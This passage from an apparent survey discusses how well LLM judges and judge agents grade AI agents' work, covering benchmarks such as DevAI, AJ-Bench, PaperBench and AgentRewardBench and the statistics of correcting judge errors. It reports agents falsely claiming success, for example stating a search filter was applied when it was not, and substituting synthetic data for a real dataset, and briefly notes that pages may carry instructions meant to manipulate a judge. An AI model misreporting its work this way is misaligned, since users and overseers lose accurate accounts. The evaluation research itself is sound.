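Zhuge and colleagues price the AI experts' time at minimum wage. Real experts would charge more, so the cost saving is probably larger than they report. But they compare the judge agent with three experts and a long discussion, when it was about as accurate as one expert. One expert working alone needed about 19 hours, or $290 at the same rate, and the judge agent would still cost only about a tenth of that. Neither calculation includes the work of writing the 365 requirements and reviewing them twice, which people had to do before any judge could start.

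### How far the claim of human-level reliability holds

Zhuge and colleagues claim "human-level reliability" for the method in a summary for general readers, and in the abstract they call it as reliable as their human baseline. The agreement rates broadly support these claims if the baseline is a single expert and the judge has trajectories. But a simple majority vote of the three experts beat the judge agent by 3 to 7 points on every coding agent, so the rates don't support the claims if the baseline is several experts together.

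The standard came from the same three experts, which probably favours them over the judge. Each expert helped shape the consensus and could argue for their own first-round verdicts, while the judge agent had no such influence. But the standard could also favour the judge, because the experts co-wrote the paper and the team designed the judge to imitate how people evaluate such work. Their shared reading of an unclear requirement could have influenced both the consensus and the judge.

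Zhuge and colleagues later checked the consensus with ten students in AI-related fields who had no direct connection to the project. The students judged seven of OpenHands' tasks, with 42 requirements, and their majority verdict matched the consensus on 40 of them. The three authors' view of the tasks is therefore unlikely to be unusual. But the sample was small, and if the requirements are independent, the true agreement rate could be from about 84% to 99%. The check also did not cover GPT-Pilot, where the experts and the judge agent differed most.

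Agreement with the experts also cannot reveal faults that both the experts and the judge missed. Two of the three experts did not run the code, and neither did the judge. If a script looked correct but crashed when run, and the trajectory contained no sign of this, the experts and the judge could all accept it, which would count as agreement. The expert who ran code may have caught some of these cases and persuaded the others.

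Zhuge and colleagues also chose the judge's modules by their effect on agreement for OpenHands, then reported the resulting 90.44% as its performance on those runs. Tuning and testing on the same runs tends to give a higher score than the judge would get on new tasks. OpenHands is the only agent on which the judge beat the best expert, and the margin of two requirements could easily come from this tuning.

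A judge that is accurate on single requirements can still be wrong about whole tasks. If tasks had six or seven requirements each and errors were independent, a judge that was right about 90% of requirements would get every verdict right on only about half of the tasks. The real figure should be higher, because errors probably cluster in difficult tasks. Still, in the study, the experts found that GPT-Pilot had completed one task, while the judge agent, with or without trajectories, found that it had completed three, so at least two of those passes were wrong.

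DevAI contains too few completed tasks to measure this kind of error properly. No agent met more than about 29% of the requirements on the dependent count, and many failures must have been easy to recognise. MetaGPT saved fewer than one code file for every two tasks, and a missing file is easy to notice. Agents that finish most of their work leave subtler faults, and the 2025 version gives some evidence of how the judge handles them. Zhuge and colleagues sorted 36 of the judge's errors by type, and half concerned datasets or data processing. In one case, the requirement was to tune a model's learning rate and batch size. The judge accepted the code because it set both values, while the experts rejected it because nothing had been tuned. In another, OpenHands had replaced a well-known collection of news articles with synthetic data. According to the written analysis, the judge checked the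 file's path and contents and mistook the data for the real collection, but the accompanying table lists the judge as rejecting the work and the experts as accepting it.

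## Does a judge that investigates do better than one that only reads?

A judge may need to investigate because the decisive evidence may lie outside the record. You et al. describe two kinds of missing evidence. One is the state of a file, database or live page after the run, as with the missing tables, and the other is facts the judge lacks. A judge of a medical report may not have the current prescribing information, and if it relies on memory, it may also reject a valid method that is new to it.

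*OpenComputer* (2026) gives some idea of how much access to the result matters. Human annotators labelled 120 runs by agents that operate desktop software. An LLM judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions matched the human verdict on 95 runs. A program that used the same checklist but inspected the application's state afterwards matched it on 113. The program checked the result directly, without any model of the task. A judge agent is supposed to have the same access without needing a new program for every task.

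### Checking sources along a tree

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) presents 130 tasks in which an agent searches the live web, for example for furniture that fits a budget, and returns an answer with links. A reference answer would soon be out of date, but the person who sets a task knows what any good answer must satisfy, so the team built a separate judge for each task. A language model drafted the judges as scripts, and people corrected them in two rounds. Each judge works in three steps:

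1. An extractor, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, picks out the names, prices and links in the answer.
2. A verifier, running on the same model, compares each claim with the page that the agent cited for it. Some criteria, such as the budget, need only the answer itself.
3. The script combines the yes-or-no results along a tree of criteria.

Some criteria are critical, which means that the criterion above them scores zero if they fail. The others earn partial credit. The score s(v) of a criterion v that has others below it is:

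- 0, if any critical criterion directly below v scores less than 1
- the average of the non-critical criteria directly below v, if all the critical ones score 1
- 1, if all the criteria directly below v are critical and all score 1

Here is a reduced version of the furniture task, with invented results:

```
Furnish a room within a budget            0.67
├── Total is within budget (critical)     1
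├── Wardrobe                              1
│   ├── Meets the description (critical)  1
│   └── Page confirms price (critical)    1
├── Desk                                  0
│   ├── Meets the description (critical)  1
│   └── Page confirms price (critical)    0
└── Lamp                                  1
    ├── Meets the description (critical)  1
    └── Page confirms price (critical)    1
```

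The desk scores zero because the cited page shows a different price. The whole task scores 0.67, the average of 1, 0 and 1. Staying within the budget adds nothing to this average, but the task would score zero if the total were over budget. The benchmark reports both the average score and the share of tasks that score exactly 1. Real trees have 50 criteria on average, and the largest has 603.

A human evaluator checked 720 of the judges' lowest-level verdicts, from 15 tasks, and disagreed with 35. A developer of the judges then reviewed those 35 with the evaluator and attributed 27 to human error and one to sources that gave different years. That left seven errors by the judges, an accuracy of 99.03%. In four of them, the evidence was in a collapsed part of a page that the judge's software had not opened.

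This figure is probably somewhat too high. The developer reviewed only the disagreements, so shared mistakes would be missed. Before the review, the agreement rate was 95.1%. As on DevAI, small error rates add up over a whole task. A tree has 34 lowest-level criteria on average, and if errors were independent, a 1% error rate would put at least one wrong verdict in more than a quarter of trees that size. A wrong verdict on a critical criterion can change the whole score. The judge also assumes that the cited pages are truthful, so it would accept a false claim if a cited page supported it.

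### Creating the situation to be judged

Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist anywhere, because the agent never had occasion to show the behaviour in question. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, tested agents that play members of a five-person family in a life-simulation game. A designer may want to know how a character responds to an insult, but in an ordinary session perhaps nobody insults it. Their judge therefore joins the game as a member of the family. For each of 32 criteria, it does the following:

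1. It inspects the scene with read-only tools, to learn who is nearby, how the characters are related and what has just happened.
2. It plans a situation and decides what would count as a pass or a fail.
3. It creates the situation through the same dialogue and actions as any other character, for example by asking for a coffee.
4. It observes the reply and what the character does next, since a character may agree to fetch the coffee and then do something else.
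5. It returns a verdict, or tries again with a different approach if the evidence is too thin.

Ryu and colleagues compared this judge with two others that used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, but had only recordings of sessions. One read each recording once, and the other could search it and re-read events. All three could answer "insufficient", which counted as wrong if the human label was pass or fail.

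| Judge | Gave a pass or fail | Matched human label | Human passes matched | Human fails matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the recording | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searches the recording | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Joins the game | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

The judge that joined the game did best mainly because it had evidence to judge. When the searching judge did give a pass or fail, it was right about two thirds of the time or more, according to the published totals, much like the judge in the game. The gap was widest on conflict between characters, where the judge in the game matched 96% of the human labels and the other two matched 17%. On memory of earlier events, the judge in the game matched only 33%, because the evidence was spread over a long history.

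The comparison doesn't isolate judging ability, because the judge in the game took part in new sessions and so saw different behaviour from the other two. Ryu and colleagues still scored all three against the same human labels. The two judges with recordings are easier to compare. Being able to search its recording raised agreement by seven points, a modest gain for a judge that still couldn't look beyond the recording.

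### Groups of judges

A developer can also use several judges. You et al. distinguish groups that divide the work from groups that debate. CodeVisionary, which judges code, gathers evidence for each requirement by running the program, analysing its source, inspecting its interface and searching the web before it gives a score. In GEMA-Score, which judges medical reports, one part extracts the clinical findings and later parts score them. A developer can trace such a verdict back through each stage, but later stages can't score a finding that the first stage missed.

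In CollabEval, judges first assess the work separately, then debate their assessments. The system checks whether they agree or have stopped changing their verdicts, and a final judge gives the final verdict. An objection can expose an assumption that one judge made without noticing, but the judges can also settle on a wrong answer and drop the objection of the one judge that had good evidence.

Judges that only debate the record are still LLM judges, but some systems use debate to decide whether to look for more evidence. They collect arguments for and against a claim and base the decision on the difference in confidence between the two sides. Researchers also study debate separately as a way to supervise stronger systems.

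### A comparison on fixed answers

You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three models that reason at length but only read. The agentic judges are TIR-Judge, Agentic Reward Model, Multi-Agent Verification, VerifiAgent and Themis. All of them use tools except Multi-Agent Verification, which gives different aspects of an answer to different verifiers and adds up their approvals. The readers are RRM, RM-R1 and Think-RM. The overall scores, in per cent, were:

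| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| RRM (reads only) | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 (reads only) | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM (reads only) | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

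The agentic judges do not consistently outperform the readers. TIR-Judge leads on RewardBench and is almost ten points ahead of the best reader on RM-Bench, but all the other agentic judges score below all three readers there. On JudgeBench, two readers slightly outscore TIR-Judge. Even on JudgeBench's maths problems, where one might expect running code to help, TIR-Judge scores 71.8%, compared with 83.2% for RRM, a reader.

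These results are weak evidence about judging agents. Each benchmark presents fixed pairs of answers, on subjects such as chat, safety, maths and code, and the judge picks the better one. The judge could run some code or look up a fact, but it has no workspace to inspect and no database that an agent may have left in the wrong state. You and colleagues themselves conclude that the benchmarks only partly capture the search for evidence. The judges also differ in more than their tools. For example, VerifiAgent ran on Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, while the judges that only read were trained specifically to judge. A fair test would use the same model and the same agent runs, and change only whether the judge can investigate.

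### The same model with and without tools

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench*. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks that involved searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the environment to its final state. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 then judged each run twice, once from the record alone and once with tools to inspect the environment or search the web. The correct labels came mostly from human review and scripts that checked the runs, but one group of search tasks was labelled by a vote of six models.

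The main measure was F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). F1 doesn't count correctly rejected runs, so a lenient judge can score well. The table therefore also shows the two error rates, averaged over the benchmark's seven groups of tasks. The last row, calculated from the published rates, shows how a judge that passes everything would score.

| Judge | F1 (× 100) | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly failed |
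|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, reading only | 59.0 | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini, with tools | 72.4 | 26% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reading only | 64.5 | 38% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with tools | 77.3 | 34% | 15% |
| Always "success" | 67 | 100% | 0% |

Tools raised F1 by about 13 points for both models. GPT-5 mini passed fewer failures and rejected fewer successes. DeepSeek mostly became better at recognising successes and still passed about a third of the failures. On the database tasks it passed 57% of the failures, even though it could query the database. For a developer who needs a judge to catch false claims of success, tools would improve DeepSeek much less than the F1 gain suggests.

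The gain also depended on the type of task. For GPT-5 mini, it was 31 points on presentations and less than two on databases. The record of a database task probably already contains the results of the agent's queries, while it is hard to tell from a list of clicks what the finished slide looks like. Scores were sometimes lower with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for judging file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools. GPT-5 mini scored 60.8 on one group of search tasks when it only read, and 51.1 when it used tools through a different agent framework.

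Shi and colleagues claim that their judges with tools consistently beat the best models that only read. Their results support this for DeepSeek but not for GPT-5 mini, which scored lower with tools than the 75.1 that Gemini 3 Pro scored by only reading.

Some of the gain may come from more careful checking rather than from the tools. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a structured checking procedure without tools improved substantially on the base model in tests on maths answers, and access to Python improved it further. Shi and colleagues' comparison can't fully separate these effects. But they found that more rounds of interaction with the environment raised scores, while more reasoning effort did not reliably help a judge that already had tools, which suggests that the evidence the judge gathered mattered.

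Reports differ on how much the extra checks cost. Shi and colleagues describe the cost as substantially higher and for that reason tested their additional models on only part of the benchmark, but on DevAI the judge agent cost hardly more than the LLM judge. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) shows that a judge agent's design affects its cost, speed and accuracy. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a judge called Sauron, which fetches only what each criterion needs, reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97. It had a higher F1 than another judge agent, Gandalf, and cost 23% less. Grading ten runs one at a time took Sauron 17 minutes and Gandalf 71. A third system, which judged from the changes between snapshots of the environment, cost 6.9 times as much as Sauron and did slightly worse.

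An LLM judge in the same study did not exceed an F1 of 0.70 with any of eight models. But it saw only the agent's final response, so the gap overstates the advantage of investigating over reading the whole trajectory.

### Errors that investigation brings

A judge with access to a tool may still use it on the wrong question. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network, where one layer was set to take 256 inputs instead of 512. The agent edited something unrelated. The judge read the whole file and worked hard to trace how data flowed through the network, but it never checked the size of the faulty layer. Shi and colleagues classify this as misreading a tool's output, though it seems closer to checking the wrong claim, since the agent's edit had drawn the judge's attention away from the bug.

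Judges rarely chose the wrong tool. When DeepSeek judged file tasks, about 56% of its errors came from misreading results and 37% from faulty reasoning about evidence it had read correctly. One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, and the agent had left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven pairs and noted that a strict reading required moving both copies, but accepted the agent's interpretation as defensible. A human grader might well have done the same, so the error may be partly due to the wording of the instruction. In another case, the judge found that the required file did not exist and concluded that the run had failed, but the system recorded a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of room for its final verdict or that the software picked up an earlier output.

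An early mistake can also spread to later checks. Some criteria in *Mind2Web 2* form a sequence, such as finding a paper and then its first author's email address. If the judge wrongly rejects the paper, it never considers the address. On DevAI, the judge did slightly worse when it could consult its earlier verdicts. A judge that keeps notes from one case to the next could repeat a mistake across many cases.

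Finally, a judge that acts on a system can change what it is trying to measure. If it tests an online shop by placing an order, a later check will find one item fewer in stock. In the life-simulation game, the judge could give away the right behaviour in its question or perform it for the character. Ryu and colleagues added a filter that rejects such questions, and they separate what a character promises from what it later does, which is harder for the judge to prompt. A page or file that the judge opens may also contain instructions meant to manipulate it.

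Shi and colleagues gave each office task its own copy of the environment, so a judge could not disturb the evidence for another run. This works only if replaying the agent's actions always leads to the same state, so they had to leave out tasks where it did not. A judge checking an agent's work in a live booking system would have no such copy and would have to limit itself to checks that change nothing.

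## How much human labour can a judge replace?

A judge can replace the human work of going through each agent's run and deciding whether it succeeded. People still have to write the tasks and rubrics, prepare reference answers where a task has one, and label a sample of runs to find out how often the judge is wrong. They write the tasks and rubrics once, but every run has to be graded, so a judge saves the most work when many agents attempt the same tasks. On DevAI, a judge took two hours to grade runs that had taken three experts 86.5 hours.

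### Grading attempts to replicate research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, shows the division of labour in more detail. An agent receives one of 20 machine learning papers and must write code that reproduces its results, without looking at the original code. The benchmark's software then runs the agent's script on a fresh machine, so that graders can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. Each paper's rubric is a tree of requirements. A judge marks each of the lowest-level requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers, as met or not met, and each higher level receives a weighted average of the scores below it.

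The rubrics were the slowest part to make. Two research engineers drafted each one, colleagues reviewed it several times, and one of the paper's original authors checked it. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. A rubric took "many tens of hours" on average, spread over several weeks. Models such as o1 helped the team understand the papers but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish.

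Grading by hand is also slow. Starace and colleagues divided the requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes, but a paper has 416 of them on average, so grading a single submission could take up to 104 hours. They report that it took tens of hours in early trials. In their cost comparison, they assume 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200, compared with about $66 for their judge, which runs on o3-mini.

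This judge falls between an LLM judge and a judge agent. If a submission is too long to read in full, the model ranks the files by relevance to the requirement and reads up to ten of them. It chooses the files only once, cannot follow up on what it finds and does not run code itself.

To test the judge, the team graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The judge's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 each averaged 0.83 across the papers. It was best at deciding whether results matched the paper (F1 of 0.94) and worst at deciding whether code correctly implemented a method (0.72), which it did without seeing the script's output. Replacing o3-mini with o1 raised the overall F1 to only 0.84 and the cost to $830. Starace and colleagues consider the judge a reasonable stand-in for a person, though less accurate than an expert.

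In the main experiment, six models attempted each of the 20 papers three times, producing 360 submissions. At 12 hours each, experts would have needed 4,320 hours to grade them. If "many tens of hours" per rubric means about 50, the rubrics took about 1,000 hours to write, so the judge saved roughly four times as many hours as the rubrics took. But a developer who tested one agent once would have only 20 submissions, which experts could grade in 240 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to write the rubrics.

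Labelling can also take longer than writing the tasks. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators went through agents' runs on 305 desktop tasks and marked, step by step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible and whether the agent completed it. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, and the whole set took more than 5,000 person-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an LLM judge, labelled the same runs for about $250. It judged subgoal completion correctly 94.1% of the time, close to a second human reviewer's 95.6%, but its F1 on feasibility was only 61.9, against the reviewer's 91.6. Wang and colleagues needed human labels for both questions to learn that the model could replace annotators on completion but not on feasibility.

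### Why an untested judge can mislead

The success rate that a judge reports mixes real successes with false positives. If θ is the share of runs that succeed, r is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate (the share of failed runs that it passes), then:

reported rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here is the calculation for two invented agents, with a recall like that of PaperBench's judge:

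| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 30% |
| Judge's recall | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Successes passed, as a share of all runs | 29.1% | 24.9% |
| Failures passed, as a share of all runs | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| Reported success rate | 35.6% | 38.9% |

The judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out for A but not for B, so it puts the worse agent first.

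A high agreement rate does little to prevent errors in measured success rates or rankings. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a judge with 90% agreement can report a success rate that is 10 points too high or too low. Without further information, a developer can trust the order of two agents only if their true rates differ by more than 20 points. In one of the paper's experiments, Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama answers 79% of the questions correctly, but its key badly distorted the ranking of the ten leading models. Where Llama is wrong, its key marks correct answers as mistakes, so a model's score can fall as the model improves.

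Testing a judge once may not be enough either, because its error rates can depend on whose work it grades, as the results in *PaperBench* suggest. In a test on five papers, the judge's accuracy, precision and recall each averaged 0.83. If these averages behaved like figures from a single sample, the judge passed about 17% of the unmet requirements, and an agent that met no requirements would score about 17%. But the judge gave o3-mini's submissions an average of only 2.6%, so, leaving the rubric's weights aside, it must have passed far fewer of their unmet requirements. Those submissions probably contained so little that they were easier to reject than the partial replications in the test. If an agent's faulty work looked convincing, the judge could pass more unmet requirements than it did in the test.

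### Correcting the score with labelled runs

If people label a random sample of an agent's runs, a developer can estimate r and f from the sample and solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

This gives the correct rates, 35% for A and 30% for B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction of this kind, with confidence intervals that account for chance in both the judged runs and the labelled sample. Published results usually omit such intervals.

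The developer needs labels from each agent's own runs. If the two samples were pooled and gave a false positive rate of 15% for both agents, the formula would put A at 30% and B at 35%, which is still the wrong order. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that can also allow for error rates that vary between kinds of output. According to the paper, most developers still treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough remedies, such as asking the judge several times.

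Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating r and f separately. It takes the judge's average over a large set of runs and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's average on N runs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on n labelled runs

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of B's runs and passes 38.9% of them. People label another 100 runs and find 30 successes. The judge passes 25 of those 30 and 14 of the 70 failures, so its pass rate on these 100 runs is 39%, which is 9 points above the human figure of 30%. Subtracting 9 points from 38.9% gives an estimate of 29.9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for any number of runs in each set.

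A method that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case. The variance, which measures how much the estimate moves by chance, has two parts:

variance = Var(judge's verdict) / N + Var(human label − judge's verdict) / n

More judging shrinks the first part, but only more human labels shrink the second. In the example, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 4.5 points, compared with 4.6 if the developer had used only the 100 human labels. The judge gets 19 of the 100 labelled runs wrong, which makes the correction almost as uncertain as the human average.

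A weighted version does better, because it relies on the judge only to the extent that the judge's verdicts correlate with the human labels. With the best weight, which is about one half here, the standard error falls to 3.8 points. The 100 human labels then give about the same precision as 147 would without a judge.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any method of this kind could save. Let ρ be the correlation between the true results and the judge's verdicts. They prove that even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most:

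1 / (1 − ρ²)

For agent B, ρ² is about 0.35, so the factor is at most 1.54. The paper then proves that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the agent's success rate. The factor is then at most 2, so such a judge can at best halve the number of true labels that people must provide.

When an agent usually succeeds, a judge that is right about 90% of runs can still be wrong about half of those it marks as failed. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and the judge makes 10 errors. If the judge catches all 10 failures, its errors must all be successes that it marked as failed, so only 10 of its 20 "failed" verdicts are right. If it catches only 5 failures, the 5 it missed are half of its errors and the other 5 must be successes that it marked as failed, so half of its "failed" verdicts are again right. If it made more than 10 errors,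 a smaller share would be right.

For a judge that does better than chance, the correlation can be written as:

ρ² = (v − a) / (1 − a) × (t − j) / (1 − j)

- a is the share of runs that fail
- j is the share of runs that the judge fails
- v is the share of the judge's "failed" verdicts that are right
- t is the share of failures that the judge catches

Since v is at most one half, the first fraction is at most one half. The second is at most 1, so ρ² is also at most one half. In the example, 100 labels would be worth about 180 if the judge caught all 10 failures, and about 125 if it caught 5.

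Measuring a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 runs graded by experts. A judge at the limit would halve that to about 193, but experts would still have to grade that many for each new agent.

The proof assumes that each run either succeeds or fails, that people label a random sample of runs, and that their labels are correct. It also assumes that the method is right on average and doesn't use knowledge of which kinds of run the judge tends to get wrong. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts, if the crowdworkers are less accurate than the model under test.

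Some of these conditions can be relaxed. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference if the judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Sampling separately from different groups of questions may save somewhat more human labour, but for leading models the gain over ordinary grouped sampling rarely exceeded a factor of two.

Dorner and colleagues tested LLM judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. When the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The tests used fixed questions and single replies, and neither the judges nor the models they judged were agents.

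### Can investigation beat the limit?

The theorem depends only on how often the judge is right, so it still applies to a judge agent that can open files and run code. The judge has to be right more often than the agent succeeds. This is plausible when checking the work is much easier than doing it, as when the judge clicks a button to see whether it works instead of building the application. Dorner and colleagues name such tasks as an exception, along with tasks that have plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator.

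The error rates from *AJ-Bench* and the precision and recall of the judge agent Sauron give a rough estimate of the human labour saved. The table assumes that half of the runs succeed and that the judge can grade unlimited runs.

| Judge | What 100 human labels would be worth |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, reading only | 105 |
| GPT-5 mini, with tools | 125 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reading only | 109 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with tools | 137 |
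| Sauron, with tools | about 570 |

Tools helped both *AJ-Bench* models, but neither came close to doubling the value of a label, because they made too many errors. The theorem doesn't apply to them here, since they were right about more than half of the runs. Sauron shows that a judge agent can increase the value of a label by well over a factor of two, provided that its measured accuracy holds for the agent being judged.

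This advantage could disappear as agents improve. If an agent succeeded in 97% of its runs and Sauron's error rates stayed the same, Sauron would be right slightly less often than the agent, and 100 labels would be worth only about 180. A judge that can save a lot of labelling on today's agents can therefore save much less on better agents if its error rates don't change.

### Panels that look for problems

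The theorem limits how precisely a developer can measure a success rate with a given number of labels. This limit doesn't apply to finding faults to fix, since a person can check each reported fault separately.

In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) studied both uses with panels of up to 32 judge agents. Each judge has a persona with an occupation, a level of expertise and a personality, and holds its own conversation with the chatbot under test. After every reply, it records a score and any problems in a diary. For example, when one reply gave general troubleshooting advice, a judge playing a technology executive complained that it ignored the error code he had supplied, while one playing a student found it clear but wanted an explanation of the cause. The main experiment covered 15 tasks and two pairings of judge and chatbot. Its 960 conversations cost $229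 in total.

For comparison, 43 online participants held 86 conversations with one of the chatbots, GPT-5.4, and rated it on the same scale from 0 to 1. Two people's scores for the same task differed by 0.201 on average, while a person's score differed from an agent's by 0.188. Jung and Na had set a margin of 0.05 for treating these two averages as equivalent, and the 90% confidence interval for the gap between them, from −0.038 to 0.012, lies within that margin.

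This shows that the agents' scores were not unusual, but a judge could pass the test without assessing anything. A judge that always gave the median human score for the task would differ from people no more than they differ from one another. Matching the participants is also not a demanding standard, since 23 of the 43 described themselves as novices.

Larger panels gave steadier scores and found more problems, but at different rates. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. Reliability here is the share of variation in a panel's average scores that reflects real differences between tasks rather than chance or the choice of judges. The problem counts come from Jung and Na's fitted curve, 7.8 × N^0.69, and are counted after software merged duplicate problems.

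| Judges (N) | Reliability | Distinct problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 33 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 53 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 85 |

Going from 16 judges to 32 hardly improves reliability but finds about 60% more problems. The number of problems found grows as a power of the number of judges. The exponent depends on how similar two complaints must be to count as one, and ranged from 0.47 to 0.90 over the settings Jung and Na tried. In every setting, each additional judge found fewer new problems than the one before.

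The gain in reliability is what simple averaging would produce. If one judge has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a panel of N judges a reliability of N × R / (1 + (N − 1) × R), which matches the figures in the table. Jung and Na also ran 32 identical judges without personas, and reliability rose in the same way, from 0.30 to 0.93. But averaging, like voting, cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, so a reliable score could still be wrong.

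The study gives only indirect evidence about which problems only people or only agents would find. After each task, participants read three of the agents' diaries. In 41% of cases they said that the AI had found problems they had missed, and in 19% that they had found problems the AI had missed. The comparison favours the agents, because each participant had one conversation and the agents had three. Jung and Na did not sort the problems by who found them, so the study cannot show whether people notice particular kinds of problem that agents overlook.

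Jung and Na recommend four agents for routine monitoring, 8 to 12 for periodic audits, and a panel alongside a human study before a product launch. They see the panels as a first pass to find possible problems for human reviewers to examine, but they did not check how many of the reported problems were real. For about $10, a panel of 32 agents can list some 85 possible problems for a task, and a person still has to work out which need fixing.

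## How often do judges agree with human experts?

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six researchers who study web agents labelled 1,302 runs that four models had produced on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, including WebArena. For each run, they judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. They worked from the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning, and could consult the website when the screenshots weren't enough.

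Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks and with 12 LLM judges that read only a record of each run. The most precise judge ran on GPT-4o and read the agent's actions and reasoning, plus a text outline of the final page. Its recall was 83.1% and its precision was 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it judged successful were failures. The rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. One check rejected a correct answer about the national park nearest to Portland, Maine, because the agent wrote a full sentence instead of "Acadia National Park".

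The experts did not always agree with one another either. A second expert relabelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena and gave the same verdict on success in 89.3% of cases. About 42% of those runs succeeded, so this agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.78 if both experts judged similar numbers of runs successful. Lù and colleagues did not measure agreement between experts for the other agents or benchmarks.

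Precision depends partly on how often agents succeed, because when most runs fail, a judge has more chances to mistake a failure for a success. The GPT-4o judge had 94.6% precision on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, but 63.0% on the harder WorkArena++, where the agents completed between 9% and 18% of the tasks. No judge was best on all five benchmarks.

The judges were much worse at detecting side effects. When a judge running on GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time, whichever version of the page the judge received. A developer using such a judge to find agents that buy the wrong products would have to read about 14 flagged runs to find one real case.

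### What the web judges got wrong

Lù and colleagues describe four common kinds of mistake made by the GPT-4o judge. In one, the agent misreads the page and the judge accepts its account. For example, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshots, accepted the claim.

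In another, the agent falsely claims success. For example, one agent tried several times to apply a search filter, never managed it, and then wrote that the filter was in place. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning.

The judge also overlooked parts of the instruction. One user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put the right cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

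Finally, the judge sometimes misinterpreted an agent's actions. In one case, an agent found the driving time a user had asked for but reported the task as impossible. The judge saw the driving time on the screen and marked the run as successful.

### Choosing what the judge reads

A judge can also fail because the record is too long or because it contains the wrong material. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each run, and a third settled any disagreement. The team also built an LLM judge called WebJudge, which works in three steps:

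1. It lists the key points of the task. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and a minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those that reach a set threshold.
3. It decides whether the agent succeeded, using the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge only reads the record, but it chooses which parts to read closely. It never receives the agent's final reply, because Xue and colleagues found that these replies often contained false statements. The table compares how often WebJudge and two older methods agree with people, with each method running on the same two models.

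| Method | What it reads | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | Screenshots and final reply | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge | Actions and final screenshot | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebJudge | Actions and selected screenshots | 83.6% | 85.7% |

Most of the agents failed about 70% of the tasks, so these agreement rates should be compared with a baseline. Giving every run by an agent that agent's more common verdict would have matched people about 67% of the time. A fourth method, AgentTrek, relied on the agents' reasoning and matched people on 66.9% of runs by three agents that had failed about 70% of their tasks. Rejecting all of those runs would have matched people more often.

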